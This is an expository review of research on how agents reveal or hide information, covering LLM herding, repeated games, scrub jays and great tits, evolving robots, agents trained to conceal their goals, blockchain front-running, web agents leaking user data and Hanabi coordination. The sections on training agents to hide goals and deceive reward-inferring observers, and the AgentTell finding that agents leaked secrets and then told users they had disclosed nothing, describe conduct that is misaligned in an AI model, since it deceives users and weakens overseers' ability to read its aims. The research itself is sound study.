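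Baumann and Starnini also gave the same prompts to single agents, 200 times for each combination of k accounts followed and m accounts that had shared. The proportion of yes answers is the response f(m, k). An agent that declines gets another chance whenever more of its contacts share the post, so the probability that it has shared after m contacts have done so is

F(m, k) = 1 − (1 − f(1, k)) × … × (1 − f(m, k)).

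If the agent says yes 10% of the time after one contact shares, 20% after two and 40% after three, the probability that it has shared by then is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6, or about 57%. Baumann and Starnini put these probabilities into a standard theory of spreading on networks and could predict quite accurately how far a post would go and how many initial sharers it needed to spread widely.

The prediction failed when it left out the number of accounts an agent followed. An agent almost never shared a post that 2 of its 10 contacts had shared, but if 20 of its 100 contacts had shared it, the probability was between 20% and 94%, depending on the post. A single curve based only on the proportion of sharers therefore overestimated how often agents with few contacts would share, and usually predicted that posts would spread widely more easily than they did. Sharing also depended on a post's content.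 With one sharer among three contacts, agents shared a post about gun rights 82% of the time and the other three posts at most 23% of the time.

Baumann and Starnini acknowledge that the close match is expected, since the agents had no memory and knew only the post and two numbers. Their "information cascades" are simply posts that spread, as the agents were told to maximise engagement and had no private evidence about whether a post was true. The same method might predict which songs become popular in Hashemi and colleagues' worlds, but it would need far more measurements because a song agent responds to 48 counts at once.

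### The price of resisting the group

Instructing agents to resist the group might reduce herding, but deferring to the group is often sensible. Suppose an agent and four peers answer a question with two options, and each is independently right 70% of the time. If all four peers disagree with the agent, the agent has only a 7% chance of being right.

Hussain and Nielbo measured each model's resistance and receptivity. *Resistance* is the share of correct answers that a model keeps when its peers unanimously give a wrong one. *Receptivity* is the share of wrong answers that it corrects when its peers unanimously give the right one.

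Five methods reword the prompt and ask for an immediate answer. Those that significantly raised resistance also lowered receptivity, and all five fell close to a single line. *Reflection*, the strongest earlier method, raised resistance on MMLU by 7.9 percentage points but lowered receptivity by 15.3.

On those figures, Reflection increases the number of correct answers only if the model is right and its peers wrong at least about twice as often as the peers are right and the model wrong. In the example with five independent agents, the second case is about 13 times as common as the first, so Reflection would reduce the number of correct answers. It could still help if an attacker controls the peers, or if they all make a mistake that the model does not.

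Asking the model to reason before answering was the only method that avoided the trade-off between resistance and receptivity. On the MMLU subjects where the models could derive the answers, it raised resistance by 7.2 points and receptivity by 9.6. Hussain and Nielbo explain that a derivation gives the model evidence beyond its first answer and its peers' answers. On GPQA and SimpleQA, where derivations were unreliable, reasoning involved the same trade-off as the other methods. Their explanation does not extend easily to the song worlds, where reasoning models also herded less although there was nothing to derive.

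One wrong peer reversed 11.2% of correct MMLU answers, and four reversed 22.8%. The latter figure fell to 15.3% when a single peer dissented with the correct answer and to 18.6% when the wrong peers claimed to be certain, but rose slightly to 24.9% when they gave a short reason. Some of the reversed answers must have been lucky guesses. But even when Hussain and Nielbo counted only answers that one wrong peer had failed to reverse, four wrong peers reversed 14.7% of them.

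Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, argue that bad advice is more influential than good advice. They gave four smaller models the answers of six simulated peers. When the peers disagreed among themselves, the models abandoned 15.6% of their correct answers and corrected 32.7% of their wrong ones. When all six peers were wrong, the models abandoned 62.9% of their correct answers, an increase of 47 percentage points. When all six were right, the models corrected 51.5% of their wrong answers, an increase of 19 points.

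The imbalance depends partly on the starting point. In the group that disagreed, three peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one. The right answer already led, which probably reduced the harm and increased the benefit at the starting point. The final rates of 62.9% and 51.5% are much closer together than the increases. Qu and colleagues also note that the questions a model first got wrong were probably harder. One model, Qwen2.5-7B, followed unanimous peers nearly every time, whether they were wrong (95.5%) or right (98.2%).

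Labelling a peer as a leader or director had a smaller effect, pulling models towards that peer's answer whether it was right or wrong. Step-by-step reasoning reduced harm only when all the peers were wrong, and a prompt to reflect and revise made models less willing to change any answer. Qu and colleagues recommend that systems verify peers' answers instead of just counting them. This advice suits calculations and programs with tests, but it is of little use to an agent choosing among 48 unfamiliar songs.

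## How observed agents hide what they know

An agent usually has to act on its private evidence to benefit from it, but its actions can reveal that evidence to competitors. A trader who learns that one company is about to buy another can profit by buying shares in the target, but other traders may notice the purchases and guess the reason. The trader has to decide how much of the advantage to use now and how much to keep for later.

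Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler developed the theory of this problem in the 1960s. *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* (Renault, 2018) illustrates it with a small game. At the start, the state is set at random to A or B, with equal probability, and it never changes. Only one player, the informed player, learns the state. In every round, the informed player chooses top or bottom while the opponent chooses left or right, and each then sees the other's choice. The informed player earns 1 for top and left in state A or for bottom and right in state B, and 0 otherwise. The opponent loses whatever the informed player earns, but does not see the payoffs during play.

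In a single round, the informed player should choose top in state A and bottom in state B. The opponent can only guess, so the informed player earns 0.5 on average. But in a longer game, playing this way reveals the state on the first move. After that, the opponent chooses right in state A and left in state B, and the informed player earns nothing more.

The informed player can instead ignore what it knows and toss a coin in every round. It then picks the useful row half the time, and an opponent that has learned nothing picks the useful column half the time, so the informed player earns 0.25 per round. Over two rounds, this equals the 0.5 it would earn by using its knowledge immediately, and over any longer game it earns more. If the players know when the game will end, the informed player can toss the coin until the last round, then use its knowledge when the opponent can no longer respond.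 Over ten rounds, this earns 2.75.

### How much to reveal

The informed player can also reveal part of what it knows. Suppose it chooses top 75% of the time in state A and 25% of the time in state B. It earns 0.375 in the first round, more than it would by flipping the coin. But choosing top raises the opponent's probability for state A from 50% to 75%, and choosing bottom lowers it to 25%. If the informed player reveals nothing more, the opponent can then hold it to about 0.19 per round. Two such rounds cancel the first-round gain.

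To state the general result, let p be the opponent's probability for state A, and let u(p) be the most the informed player can secure per round at that belief without revealing anything more. In this game, u(p) = p(1 − p). Aumann and Maschler proved that in a long game the informed player can secure

cav u(p) = the maximum of Σ λₛ u(pₛ), where Σ λₛ pₛ = p,

and no more. Each pₛ is a belief that the opponent may end up with, and λₛ is the chance of it. By revealing more in some cases than in others, the informed player can spread the opponent's beliefs out in any way it likes, as long as they still average p. They must average p because the opponent knows the informed player's strategy and updates by Bayes' rule.

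The lowest concave curve that never falls below u is called cav u. The curve p(1 − p) is already concave, so spreading out the beliefs lowers the average payoff, and the informed player should reveal nothing. Renault gives a different game, where partial disclosure is best.

| Opponent's choice | Informed player earns in state A | Informed player earns in state B |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 4 | 0 |
| Middle | 0 | 4 |
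| Right | 2 with top, −2 with bottom | −2 with top, 2 with bottom |

An opponent that knows the state chooses middle in A and left in B, and the informed player earns 0. An opponent that knows nothing chooses right, and an informed player that ignores its knowledge also averages 0. The informed player's best strategy is to pick a row once, choosing top with 75% probability in state A and 25% in state B, and then play that row in every round. If the row is top, the opponent thinks state A is 75% likely and learns nothing further. The informed player then averages 3 if the opponent chooses left and 1 if it chooses middle or right. Partial disclosure therefore secures 1 per round, while secrecy and full disclosure both secure 0.

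In a third game, the informed player can avoid every loss by choosing the right row, even if the opponent knows the state, so it has no reason to hide what it knows.

The proof that the informed player cannot do better uses a limit on how much the opponent's beliefs can change. If two states are equally likely at the start, the opponent's probability for state A changes by at most 1/(2√n) per round on average over n rounds. This limit is 5 percentage points per round in a 100-round game and half a point in a 10,000-round game. In most rounds of a long game, the informed player's choices therefore reveal almost nothing, which means they hardly depend on what it knows.

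This result assumes a patient opponent that sees every move and a fixed state. Waizmann (2022), in *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information and Short-Run Players*, replaces the opponent with a series of short-lived ones. The result still holds if they see past actions perfectly, but if they see them imperfectly, the informed player can sometimes get a higher payoff. When the state changes over time, what the opponent has learned goes out of date. According to *Solving Two-State Markov Games with Incomplete Information on One Side* (2019), the informed player may then reveal information during play to steer the opponent away from beliefs at which secrecy yields a low payoff, whereas in the original game it needs to reveal information only at the first stage.

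### Jays that move their food

Western scrub jays store food and steal from one another's stores. Unlike the informed player, a jay that another jay has watched can change the state by moving the food.

In *Effects of experience and social context on prospective caching strategies*, Emery and Clayton (2001) studied when jays move food they have hidden. According to Scientific American's *Research Finds Thieving Birds More Distrustful than Honest Ones*, they gave 21 jays worms to hide in trays of sand, sometimes in view of another bird. If another jay knew where the food was, jays that had stolen from other birds' stores were more likely to move it than jays that had not.

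In *Food-Caching Western Scrub-Jays Keep Track of Who Was Watching When*, Dally, Emery and Clayton (2006) tested whether jays respond to which bird is present or move their food whenever they have company. The jays hid food in ice-cube trays while another jay watched, and later returned to the trays. If the same watcher was there again, they used elaborate tricks to re-hide the food, as Milius (2006) reported in *Science News*. Dally and colleagues concluded that jays remember which individual watched them store which food.

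The jays' behaviour fits what the other bird knows, but they need not represent its knowledge as people would. *Memory for what, where, when and who in nonhuman animals*, a commentary on the experiment, suggests that inborn tendencies and particular kinds of learning could together produce the same behaviour. Either account could explain the effect of past thieving. A thief might imagine what the watcher has seen, or it might have learned from its own thefts that a bird can easily find food it has watched another bird hide.

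### Tits that cover their eggs

Great tits and pied flycatchers compete for nest holes. Studies in Finland and Latvia found that flycatchers looking for a nest site tended to copy the choices of tits with many eggs and reject those of tits with few. When the two species nest near each other, flycatchers lay more eggs, but tits lay fewer and raise fewer young. The tits therefore have a reason to hide how well they are doing.

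During the laying period, tits often cover their eggs with hair. Loukola, Laaksonen and colleagues (2014), in *Active hiding of social information from information-parasites*, tested whether tits use more hair when flycatchers are nearby. Once a tit had laid her fourth egg, the researchers removed the hair from the nest and left about 2 grams of sheep's wool on the tree below. They then placed either a stuffed male pied flycatcher or a stuffed waxwing, which does not compete with tits, 5 metres away and played that species' song for five minutes. A day later, they collected the new hair and repeated the procedure with the other species.

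Across 59 nests, tits brought 0.19 grams (41%) more hair after the flycatcher than after the waxwing (p = 0.02). In the 53 nests where the researchers could measure coverage, the hair also hid about 14 percentage points more of the clutch (p < 0.001). Before the experiment, tits in Oulu had more hair on their eggs than those in Turku, 600 kilometres to the south. Loukola and colleagues suggest that tits first covered their eggs to keep them warm and that the habit later came to hide information as well.

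The experiment shows that tits respond to flycatchers, but not what the tits gain from the extra hair. In *Egg covering in cavity nesting birds may prevent nest usurpation*, Slagsvold and Wiebe (2021) propose that the hair keeps flycatchers out of the hole. Pale eggs brighten the floor of a nest, so a flycatcher at the entrance can see that no tit is there. If hair covers the eggs, the floor is dark and could conceal a tit, and tits often kill flycatchers they find inside.

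Slagsvold and Wiebe offered male flycatchers pairs of nest boxes in 93 trials. Each box held a tit nest, but only one had visible eggs. The males hesitated longer before entering the box without visible eggs, especially when the interiors were dark. A delay could help the tits, because laying females were typically away for 23 minutes at a time, and 70% of the males entered one of the experimental boxes within that time.

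On both accounts, the hair hides something from flycatchers, either the number of eggs or the owner's absence. Both predict more hair after a flycatcher visits, so Loukola and colleagues' result does not distinguish between them. The clutch-size account also requires flycatchers to use clutch size when choosing nest sites. *No evidence that nest site choice in Pied Flycatchers is mediated by assessing the clutch size of a heterospecific* reports that flycatchers in Norway settled at random with respect to the tits' choices and clutch sizes. The usurpation account, in which the hair hides the owner's absence, therefore has better support there, though flycatchers in Finland may behave differently.

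If hair does hide clutch size, it does so only as long as tits use it in the same way for large and small clutches. If only tits with many eggs covered their eggs with hair, a flycatcher could infer a large clutch from the hair alone. Likewise, the coin toss in Renault's first game hides the state only because the informed player tosses the coin in both states.

### Robots that evolved to switch off their lights

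Biologists can watch concealment evolve over hundreds of generations in simulated robots, which they cannot do in birds. Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, ran a physics-based simulation of robots in a square arena 3 metres across, with food near one corner and poison near the opposite one. The food and poison both gave off red light, and a robot could tell them apart only at very close range. Each robot gained a point for each unit of time at the food and lost one for each unit at the poison. It could also emit blue light, which other robots could see from a distance.

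A genome of 33 numbers determined how each robot responded to what it sensed. Each generation had 1,000 robots in groups of 10, and the genomes of the 200 best were passed on to the next generation with some mutation. At most eight robots could feed at once, so a robot that attracted others to the food risked losing its place. Mitri and colleagues ran 500 generations and repeated the process 20 times.

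In one version of the experiment, the robots flashed blue light at random and could not control it. As they got better at finding food, they gathered around it, so most of the light came from near the food. This made the light an inadvertent cue, and other robots evolved to approach it.

In the other version, the robots' use of light could evolve too. Mitri and colleagues measured how well it revealed the food's direction on a scale from 0 to 1. They divided each robot's view into quarters, ranked these by how much blue light each contained, and recorded how often the food lay in the brightest quarter, the second brightest and so on. If H is the entropy of those four frequencies, the measure is

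I = (H_max − H) / H_max.

The score peaked at about 0.12 in generation 16. A robot would get that score if the food were in the brightest quarter about 52% of the time and the rest of the time were split equally among the other three, so the light was a useful but rough guide. The score then fell sharply until about generation 46, as robots that stayed dark near food left more offspring. After generation 52, robots were reliably less likely to flash near food than near poison.

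The robots' blue light continued to give some information about where the food was. In the last ten generations, 61.5% of robots never flashed near food, but 11.2% flashed there more than half the time, and on average robots still moved towards blue light. Mitri and colleagues explain that selection for concealment weakened as concealment spread. Once blue light became a less reliable sign of food, fewer robots followed it, so a robot that flashed near food attracted fewer competitors and lost little by doing so. Mutation kept producing such robots, and selection was too weak to remove them all.

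The direct evidence for this explanation is modest. Selection against flashing near food was stronger when robots were more attracted to blue light, as the explanation requires, but the correlation averaged only 0.13 and was significant in 11 of the 20 runs. The researchers also cut mutation to a hundredth of its usual rate after generation 250. Robots then flashed near food a third less often, but their light revealed just as much about where the food was, because more robots had found it and the occasional flashes came from a larger crowd. Mutation therefore accounts for some of the flashing, but the crowd also helps reveal where the food is.

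The opponent in the repeated game exploits even slight evidence, so the informed player has to remove all of it. The robots faced observers that had evolved to ignore weak evidence, so partial concealment was enough.

### Training an agent to hide its goal

A designer who wants an agent to conceal its goal can reward it for doing so. Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization*, add a term to the ordinary training objective:

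J = E[r] + β I(A; G | S).

Here r is the reward for the task, and I(A; G | S) is the mutual information between the agent's action A and its goal G, given the situation S. If β is negative, the agent loses reward for actions that reveal its goal, so it learns to hide that goal. With a positive β, it learns to make the goal obvious, which helps a partner.

The information term compares what the agent does for its actual goal g with what it does on average over all possible goals:

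I(A; G | S) = E[log₂(π(a | s, g) / π₀(a | s))],

where π is the agent's policy and π₀ is that average. If the agent goes left for one goal and right for another, and the two are equally likely, each step reveals one bit. If it goes up for both, the step reveals nothing. When the term is zero, no observer can guess the goal from the actions better than chance, however clever it is. The designer can therefore train the agent alone, without a model of the observer.

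Strouse and colleagues tested this on a grid of 25 squares with possible goals in the top left and top right corners. One agent, Alice, knew which corner gave the reward. When they trained her to hide it, she went up as far as she could before turning, which took no extra steps. When they trained her to share it, she set off sideways at once. They then fixed Alice's policy and trained a second agent, Bob, who had to learn the goal by watching her. Bob took about 30% longer to reach the goal with the secretive Alice than with the open one. Each Bob trained with the same Alice throughout, so he had time to learn her habits. The researchers counted only the best of ten Bobs for each Alice.

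In a second game, Alice had to take a longer route to hide her goal. To open one of two doors, she needed either that door's own key or a master key further away, and Bob started closer to the doors than she did. Without the added term, Alice took the short route, and Bob reached the right door no later than she did in nearly every episode. With a negative β, she learned in about half of the training runs to fetch the master key, giving up some reward to keep her goal hidden for longer. When Bob trained with these Alices, he reached the right door no later than she did in much less than half of the episodes.

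Later work tries to hide an agent's whole reward function from observers that use inverse reinforcement learning. In *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2021) developed two methods for doing this and tested them on people, who identified the true reward function less reliably than when they watched an honest agent.

Adding random noise to the rewards before training is a poor way to hide the reward function, according to *Preserving the Privacy of Reward Functions in MDPs through Deception* (2024). More noise makes the agent's performance less predictable, and earlier research found that the amount of noise made no difference to how well an observer could recover the reward function. The paper distinguishes hiding the truth from giving false information to mislead the observer, and introduces a method that uses an "anti-reward" function.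 It reports that this method protects the reward function better than earlier algorithms.

An agent can mislead an observer only if the observer is wrong about the agent's policy. In Aumann and Maschler's theory, the opponent knows the informed player's strategy, so its beliefs are right on average and no strategy can bias them. A detour towards the wrong goal may fool an observer that sees the agent for the first time, but one that has seen many such detours, as Bob had with Alice's routes, will learn to discount them.

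### Bots that copy pending transactions

In the repeated game, the two players move at the same time, so the informed player can profit from its secret at least once. On a public blockchain, however, a competitor can copy an action before it takes effect.

A transaction on a blockchain such as Ethereum normally waits in a public pool until someone adds it to a block. Suppose a trader notices that a token costs 100 dollars on one automated exchange and 103 on another, and submits a transaction that buys it on the first and sells it on the second. A bot watching the pool can copy the transaction, replace the trader's address with its operator's, and test the copy on its own replica of the blockchain. If the copy makes a profit, the bot submits it with a higher fee so it will probably run first. If it does, the price gap closes, and the trader's own transaction fails or earns nothing.

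The bot doesn't have to know why the transaction is profitable. Salge and Polani argued that an agent's actions contain the relevant part of what it knows, and a pending transaction contains it in a form a program can run. The test also shows the bot the outcome before it risks anything, so it doesn't have the usual problem of copying a choice without knowing how it turned out.

Traders can avoid the public pool by sending a transaction privately to the firms that assemble blocks, but they must trust those firms, which can see the transaction. Another defence is to commit first and reveal later. For example, someone who has solved a puzzle with a prize can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the answer, wait until the blockchain has recorded it, and then publish the answer. A bot that copies the answer is too late because it has no earlier fingerprint of its own. This method suits puzzles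 and sealed bids better than price gaps, which may close during the wait.

### Agents that reveal their users' data

Language-model agents that browse the web for people can reveal private facts through what they click as well as what they type. In *SPILLage*, Roh, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of leak on the live Amazon and eBay sites. They wrote 180 shopping tasks in which the user's messages mixed relevant facts with irrelevant ones. For instance, a user who needed glucose test strips might also mention a divorce. Three OpenAI models (GPT-4o, o3 and o4-mini) attempted every task in each of two agent frameworks, for a total of 1,080 runs.

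The researchers counted a disclosure as explicit if an irrelevant fact appeared word for word in what the agent typed or clicked, and as implicit if an observer could infer it. They report that agents disclosed about five times as much through actions as through text. That figure comes from GPT-4o's explicit disclosures on Amazon in the Browser-Use framework, and their other counts for the same model and framework are more mixed.

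| | Typed text: explicit | Typed text: implicit | Clicks and scrolling: explicit | Clicks and scrolling: implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 182 | 325 | 905 | 45 |
| eBay | 58 | 62 | 28 | 58 |

With implicit disclosures included, actions revealed about 1.9 times as much as text on Amazon, but less than text on eBay. The implicit counts are less certain because the language model that judged what an observer could infer also saw the user's original request and the agent's stated next goal, which a shop cannot see. A filter that checks only what the agent types would still have missed most of the disclosures on Amazon.

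The agents in that study had no general instruction to protect the user's privacy. In *AgentTell*, Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues (2026) told agents in every session not to reveal the user's other accounts or personal details to any website. They tested six newer models, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, on websites they had built.

In one task, the agent looks up the user's role in a trade union's membership list, then signs the user up for a community event on another site. The site offers registration through the union, through several other organisations or without any organisation. Every option completes the registration, so the agent can finish the task without revealing the user's union affiliation. In 90.3% of sessions where agents had learned the affiliation, they chose the matching organisation.

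Over 7,630 sessions covering 20 kinds of secret, agents chose the option that matched the secret 61.1% of the time. When a given option did not match the secret, they chose it 1.2% of the time. Suppose a website knows that a user is equally likely to be a clinician, a developer or an educator, and that the agent knows which. At those average rates, a click on the clinicians' page would raise the probability that the user is a clinician from 33% to 96%.

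Agents protected some facts much better than others. Shahriar and colleagues measured leakage as how much more often agents chose the revealing option when they had learned the secret than when they had not. Leakage averaged 83 percentage points for ten kinds of secret, including occupation, subscription level and ownership of a document, but under 3 points for the identity of the user's bank or health provider. Agents were apparently cautious about naming an account the user held elsewhere, but often did not recognize that choosing the page for a "Plus" subscriber reveals the subscription.

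An agent's stated intentions did not reliably predict what it did. In 18.1% of sessions, the agent noted before reaching the second site that it would not share what it had learned, but it still gave the secret away in 56.7% of those sessions. In about a third of all sessions with a leak, the agent told the user afterwards that it had disclosed nothing personal.

Some of these choices may have served the user. A clinician may prefer the clinicians' collection to a general one, and an agent has to weigh that against a broad instruction about privacy. Shahriar and colleagues ensured that the general option always completed the task, but it could still be less useful. This explanation is less plausible for the community event, where registering through the union gained the user nothing. The websites were also simple, and they listed an option for each possible secret next to a general one, which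 real sites may seldom do.

Instructions may not be enough to fix the problem. Every session in *AgentTell* included an instruction, so its effect cannot be measured. In a small test on 13 users, Roh and colleagues told agents not to use irrelevant information, and the rate of disclosure rose from 58.9% to 86.0%. Removing the irrelevant facts before the agent saw them worked better. In the Browser-Use framework, it also raised the task completion rate in five of six settings, by up to 17.9 percentage points.

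Removing facts is harder when an agent needs them for one task and should withhold them in the next. In *AgentTell*, leakage averaged 70.7 points when the first task required the secret and 32.0 when it did not. Agents wrote the secret into their notes in 93.3% of sessions where the first task required it and 25.5% of sessions where it did not. Once the secret was in the notes, they leaked it more than 80% of the time in both kinds of session. Shahriar and colleagues recommend that agents carry over only what the next task needs and choose a general option whenever it is sufficient. An agent that always chose the general option would act the same way whatever it knew, like the informed player with its coin.

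But this would protect the user only from the website. Roh and colleagues cite work by Jeong and others, first released in 2025, on observers who monitor an agent's network traffic. The order and timing of the sites the agent visits can be enough to infer a user's health conditions or political views, even if the observer never sees a page.

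## How cooperating agents inform each other through actions

An agent gains by acting in ways that reveal what it knows when its observer wants the same thing. Suppose one agent sees which of four equally likely states holds and can take any of four harmless actions. Its partner sees the action but not the state. If both agents know which action stands for which state, one action gives the partner log₂ 4 = 2 bits, enough to identify the state.

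The partner can infer the state from the action only if it knows the actor's policy. There are 24 ways to pair four actions with four states. A partner that assumes an unrelated pairing will be right one time in four on average, no better than if it had not seen the action. Nine of the 24 pairings would make it wrong every time. Such a partner may also do worse than one that knows it cannot interpret the action, because it acts on every wrong guess with full confidence.

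### Hints in Hanabi

Researchers often study this problem with Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. The deck has five colours, each with three 1s, two each of 2, 3 and 4, and one 5. In the two-player game, each player holds five cards, and the team tries to build a pile in each colour from 1 to 5. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one or gives a hint. To give a hint, the player names a colour or a number and points out all the partner's cards that match. The team starts with eight hints and regains one with each discard. It loses one of its three lives when a player plays a card that does not fit. The team gets a point for each card it plays successfully, up to 25, but under strict rules it scores zero if it loses all three lives.

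A player who is told that a card is green learns its colour from the hint's literal content, even if the partner picked the hint at random. If the partner names colours only for cards that are ready to play, the player also learns that the card is playable.

*Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Song et al., 2018) describes agents that work out this second kind of information explicitly. The agents keep a *public belief*, which gives probabilities for the hidden cards based only on what all players can see, including one another's actions. Every player can calculate the same public belief, so no player has to model what the others believe about its beliefs.

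An agent that acted on the public belief alone would ignore the cards that only it can see. The trained network therefore chooses a rule instead of an action, such as "hint red if your partner's newest card is playable, and otherwise discard". The player whose turn it is applies the rule to the cards it sees. The other player also knows the rule, so it can rule out every hand that would have led to a different action. If f is what the acting player sees, B the public belief, ρ the rule and u the action, the update is

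P(f | u, B, ρ) ∝ 1[ρ(f) = u] P(f | B),

where the bracketed term is 1 if the rule gives that action for f and 0 if it does not.

Suppose the public belief gives the newest card a 30% chance of being playable. Under the example rule, a red hint raises that to 100%, and a discard lowers it to 0% because the player would have hinted if the card had been playable. Two players can start with about 6.2 × 10¹³ combinations of hands, too many for an exact calculation, so the method tracks each card separately and estimates the update from a sample of hands.

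In 2018, these agents set a record for the two-player game, averaging 24.17 points with a perfect score in 58.6% of games. Under strict rules, they averaged 23.92. The best hand-written program had averaged 23.37. An ordinary network given card counts and the literal content of hints averaged 23.92 under the more lenient rules, so the explicit update added only about a quarter of a point. This difference does not measure the value of conventions, because the ordinary network could also learn them during training.

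Some of the agents' conventions are easy to recognise. For example, after a hint of red or yellow, the partner played its newest card on its next move more than 80% of the time. This is an efficient code because players usually know least about their newest card. Foerster and colleagues also found that the belief based on actions left about 40% less uncertainty about the hidden cards than one based on literal hints and card counts.

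### Why codes fail with strangers

The rules of Hanabi don't make a red hint a better signal than a blue one for "play your newest card". In *self-play*, where an agent trains with copies of itself, the agents may by chance use one colour slightly more often as this signal. Reward then reinforces both the hint and the response. Agents in another training run can settle on a different colour.

*ConventionPlay* (2026) describes a convention as a feature of two agents' joint behaviour that, once known, is enough for them to coordinate. For example, if everyone drives on the right, drivers can avoid one another without knowing where the others are going. Some conventions yield much higher rewards than others, so agents may agree on one and still do badly.

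Researchers test for incompatible conventions with *cross-play*, which pairs agents from separate training runs. Agents trained by an earlier self-play method, SAD, averaged 23.97 points with their usual partners but only 2.52 in cross-play.

The Other-Play method trains agents to behave equivalently when the colours are swapped, which prevents codes that depend on arbitrary differences. This raised the cross-play score to 21.77. But colours and numbers are not interchangeable in Hanabi, and these agents consistently learned to use number hints to mean "play". They averaged 4.05 when paired with an agent trained to use colour hints for that purpose.

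### Learning without a private code

A small game shows what an agent might do instead. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, which a wall hides from Bob. She can signal with a light without losing points, give up 5 points to remove the wall, or end the game and take 1 point. Bob can guess the animal, which earns the pair 10 points if he is right and loses them 10 if he is wrong, or stop and take half a point.

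Alice and Bob earn 10 if they share a code for the light and lose 10 if Bob has the opposite code. Removing the wall instead earns a net 5. If Bob always guesses, and p is the probability that he reads the light as Alice intends, signalling is worth 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10 on average. This exceeds 5 only when p is above 0.75, so Alice should use the light only if she is more than 75% sure that they share a code.

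Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, developed a training method that finds the safe solution. In self-play, what an action reveals depends on the policy, and the best policy depends on what actions reveal. This circularity allows many different codes. Off-belief learning removes it by fixing how agents interpret the past. Given a history h, the agent values a new policy π₁ as

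V(h) = E[V^π₁(s)],

where s is drawn from the situations that would be likely if a fixed policy, π₀, had produced all the actions in h. Future actions come from π₁.

If π₀ acts at random, an action reveals only its literal consequences. Bob learns nothing from the light, because a random Alice would turn it on equally often for a cat and a dog. Guessing would earn zero on average, so he stops and takes 0.5 points. Alice anticipates this, so she expects 0.5 points from turning on the light, 1 from ending the game herself and 5 from removing the wall. In ten separate training runs, off-belief agents learned to remove the wall and could all play with one another.

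Training Alice as the best partner for a Bob who acts at random would not work. She would expect him to keep acting at random even after he had seen the animal, so she would end the game for 1 point. Off-belief learning instead assumes that only past actions were random.

Hu and colleagues prove that the method produces only one new policy for a given π₀ and a given amount of randomness in that policy. They can then use the new policy as π₀ and train again to get a level-2 agent. This agent assumes that its partner's past actions came from a sensible level-1 agent. If the partner passes up a move that looks good, the level-2 agent infers that the partner may know a reason not to make it.

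The table gives average scores in two-player Hanabi. Clone Bot imitates human players from an online platform.

| Method | With itself | With a separately trained agent | With Clone Bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

The SAD agents used a different network, so their scores are not directly comparable. But most of SAD's loss in score came from changing partners, which the different network does not readily explain.

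At level 1, agents trained with the method learn nothing from a partner's choices beyond their literal content. This lowers the score in Hanabi by about 3 points and loses half the possible reward in the animal game. Agents at higher levels recover most of the loss in Hanabi, but they also increasingly adopt particular conventions. Between levels 2 and 4, the average score with the colour-hinting agent rose from 18.74 to 21.78, while the score with a number-hinting agent fell from 15.99 to 14.46.

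The guarantee of a single solution holds only if agents use the same method, start from the same policy and take turns. If two agents had to pick the same one of two equally good options at once, they could choose differently unless a designer imposed an order. The method also doesn't let agents work out a new convention during a game, which people often do.

### Unfamiliar partners in 2025 and 2026

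Off-belief learning still did well in a 2025 test with more human-like partners. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) trained stand-ins for human players on 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games, then improved them with reinforcement learning that penalised departures from human play. In two-player games under strict rules, a level-4 off-belief agent averaged 21.04 with these stand-ins, close to the 22.76 the stand-ins scored with each other. Other-Play averaged 13.91, and the best method that used the small set of human games released for the challenge reached 19.41.

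DeepSeek-R1, an older reasoning model not trained specifically for Hanabi, averaged 5.43, or 9.91 when the prompt described the human players' conventions. Its median score was zero in both cases. It did better in three-player games, averaging 14.38 without the conventions and 14.62 with them. Those scores beat the other baselines, but the researchers did not test an off-belief agent with three players. They ran only 100 games with the language model, compared with 1,000 for each other method, and they note that the stand-ins still need to be checked against real people.

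Language models seem less dependent on one exact partner than agents trained by self-play. Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, tested 17 models, mostly in teams of identical copies. The best averaged about 15 points, while experienced people score roughly 18 to 23. They then put one copy of Grok 3 Mini, which averaged 14.9 with itself, into teams of o4-mini, which averaged 11.3. The mixed teams scored between those two averages.

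Perhaps these models rely mainly on literal hints and widely known strategies, which would leave fewer private conventions that could conflict, but one pairing is not enough evidence to establish this. The teams also kept their points after losing all three lives, so their scores are not comparable with DeepSeek-R1's scores under strict rules.

The animal game gives clearer evidence that language models misjudge what a stranger will understand. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) told models that they would play with independently developed partners, but mixed pairs still averaged well below the safe 5 points. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro acknowledged that any code would be arbitrary, then used the light to mean "cat". GPT-5.2 treated "dog" as the natural meaning and guessed "dog".

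Over 100 trials from the same position, Grok 4.1 Fast, Ministral and Qwen3-Max-Thinking consistently turned on the light regardless of which animal they saw, so their signals were useless even to a partner that knew their policies. Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, usually removed the wall. Newer models are not reliably better. Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 removed the wall more often when they reasoned for longer, but GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than GPT-5.2.

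When told that its partner was an identical copy, GPT-5.2 removed the wall in about 5% of trials, down from about 75%, even though this information should have made a shared code easier to use. In the other trials, it turned the light on for both animals. Renaming the signals or translating the instructions into German also changed what models did, although neither changed the payoffs.

Words can help agents coordinate, for instance if one option has a distinctive name. But when a different option stands out because of the game's structure, each agent has to guess whether its partner will follow the name or the structure. Hayler and colleagues found that agents chose inconsistently between the two. In the animal game, pairs consistently took the safe 5 points when both agents received the same general principles for coordination, written in plain language. Developers do have to give their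 agents the same principles, but they don't need to agree on a code for every game in advance.

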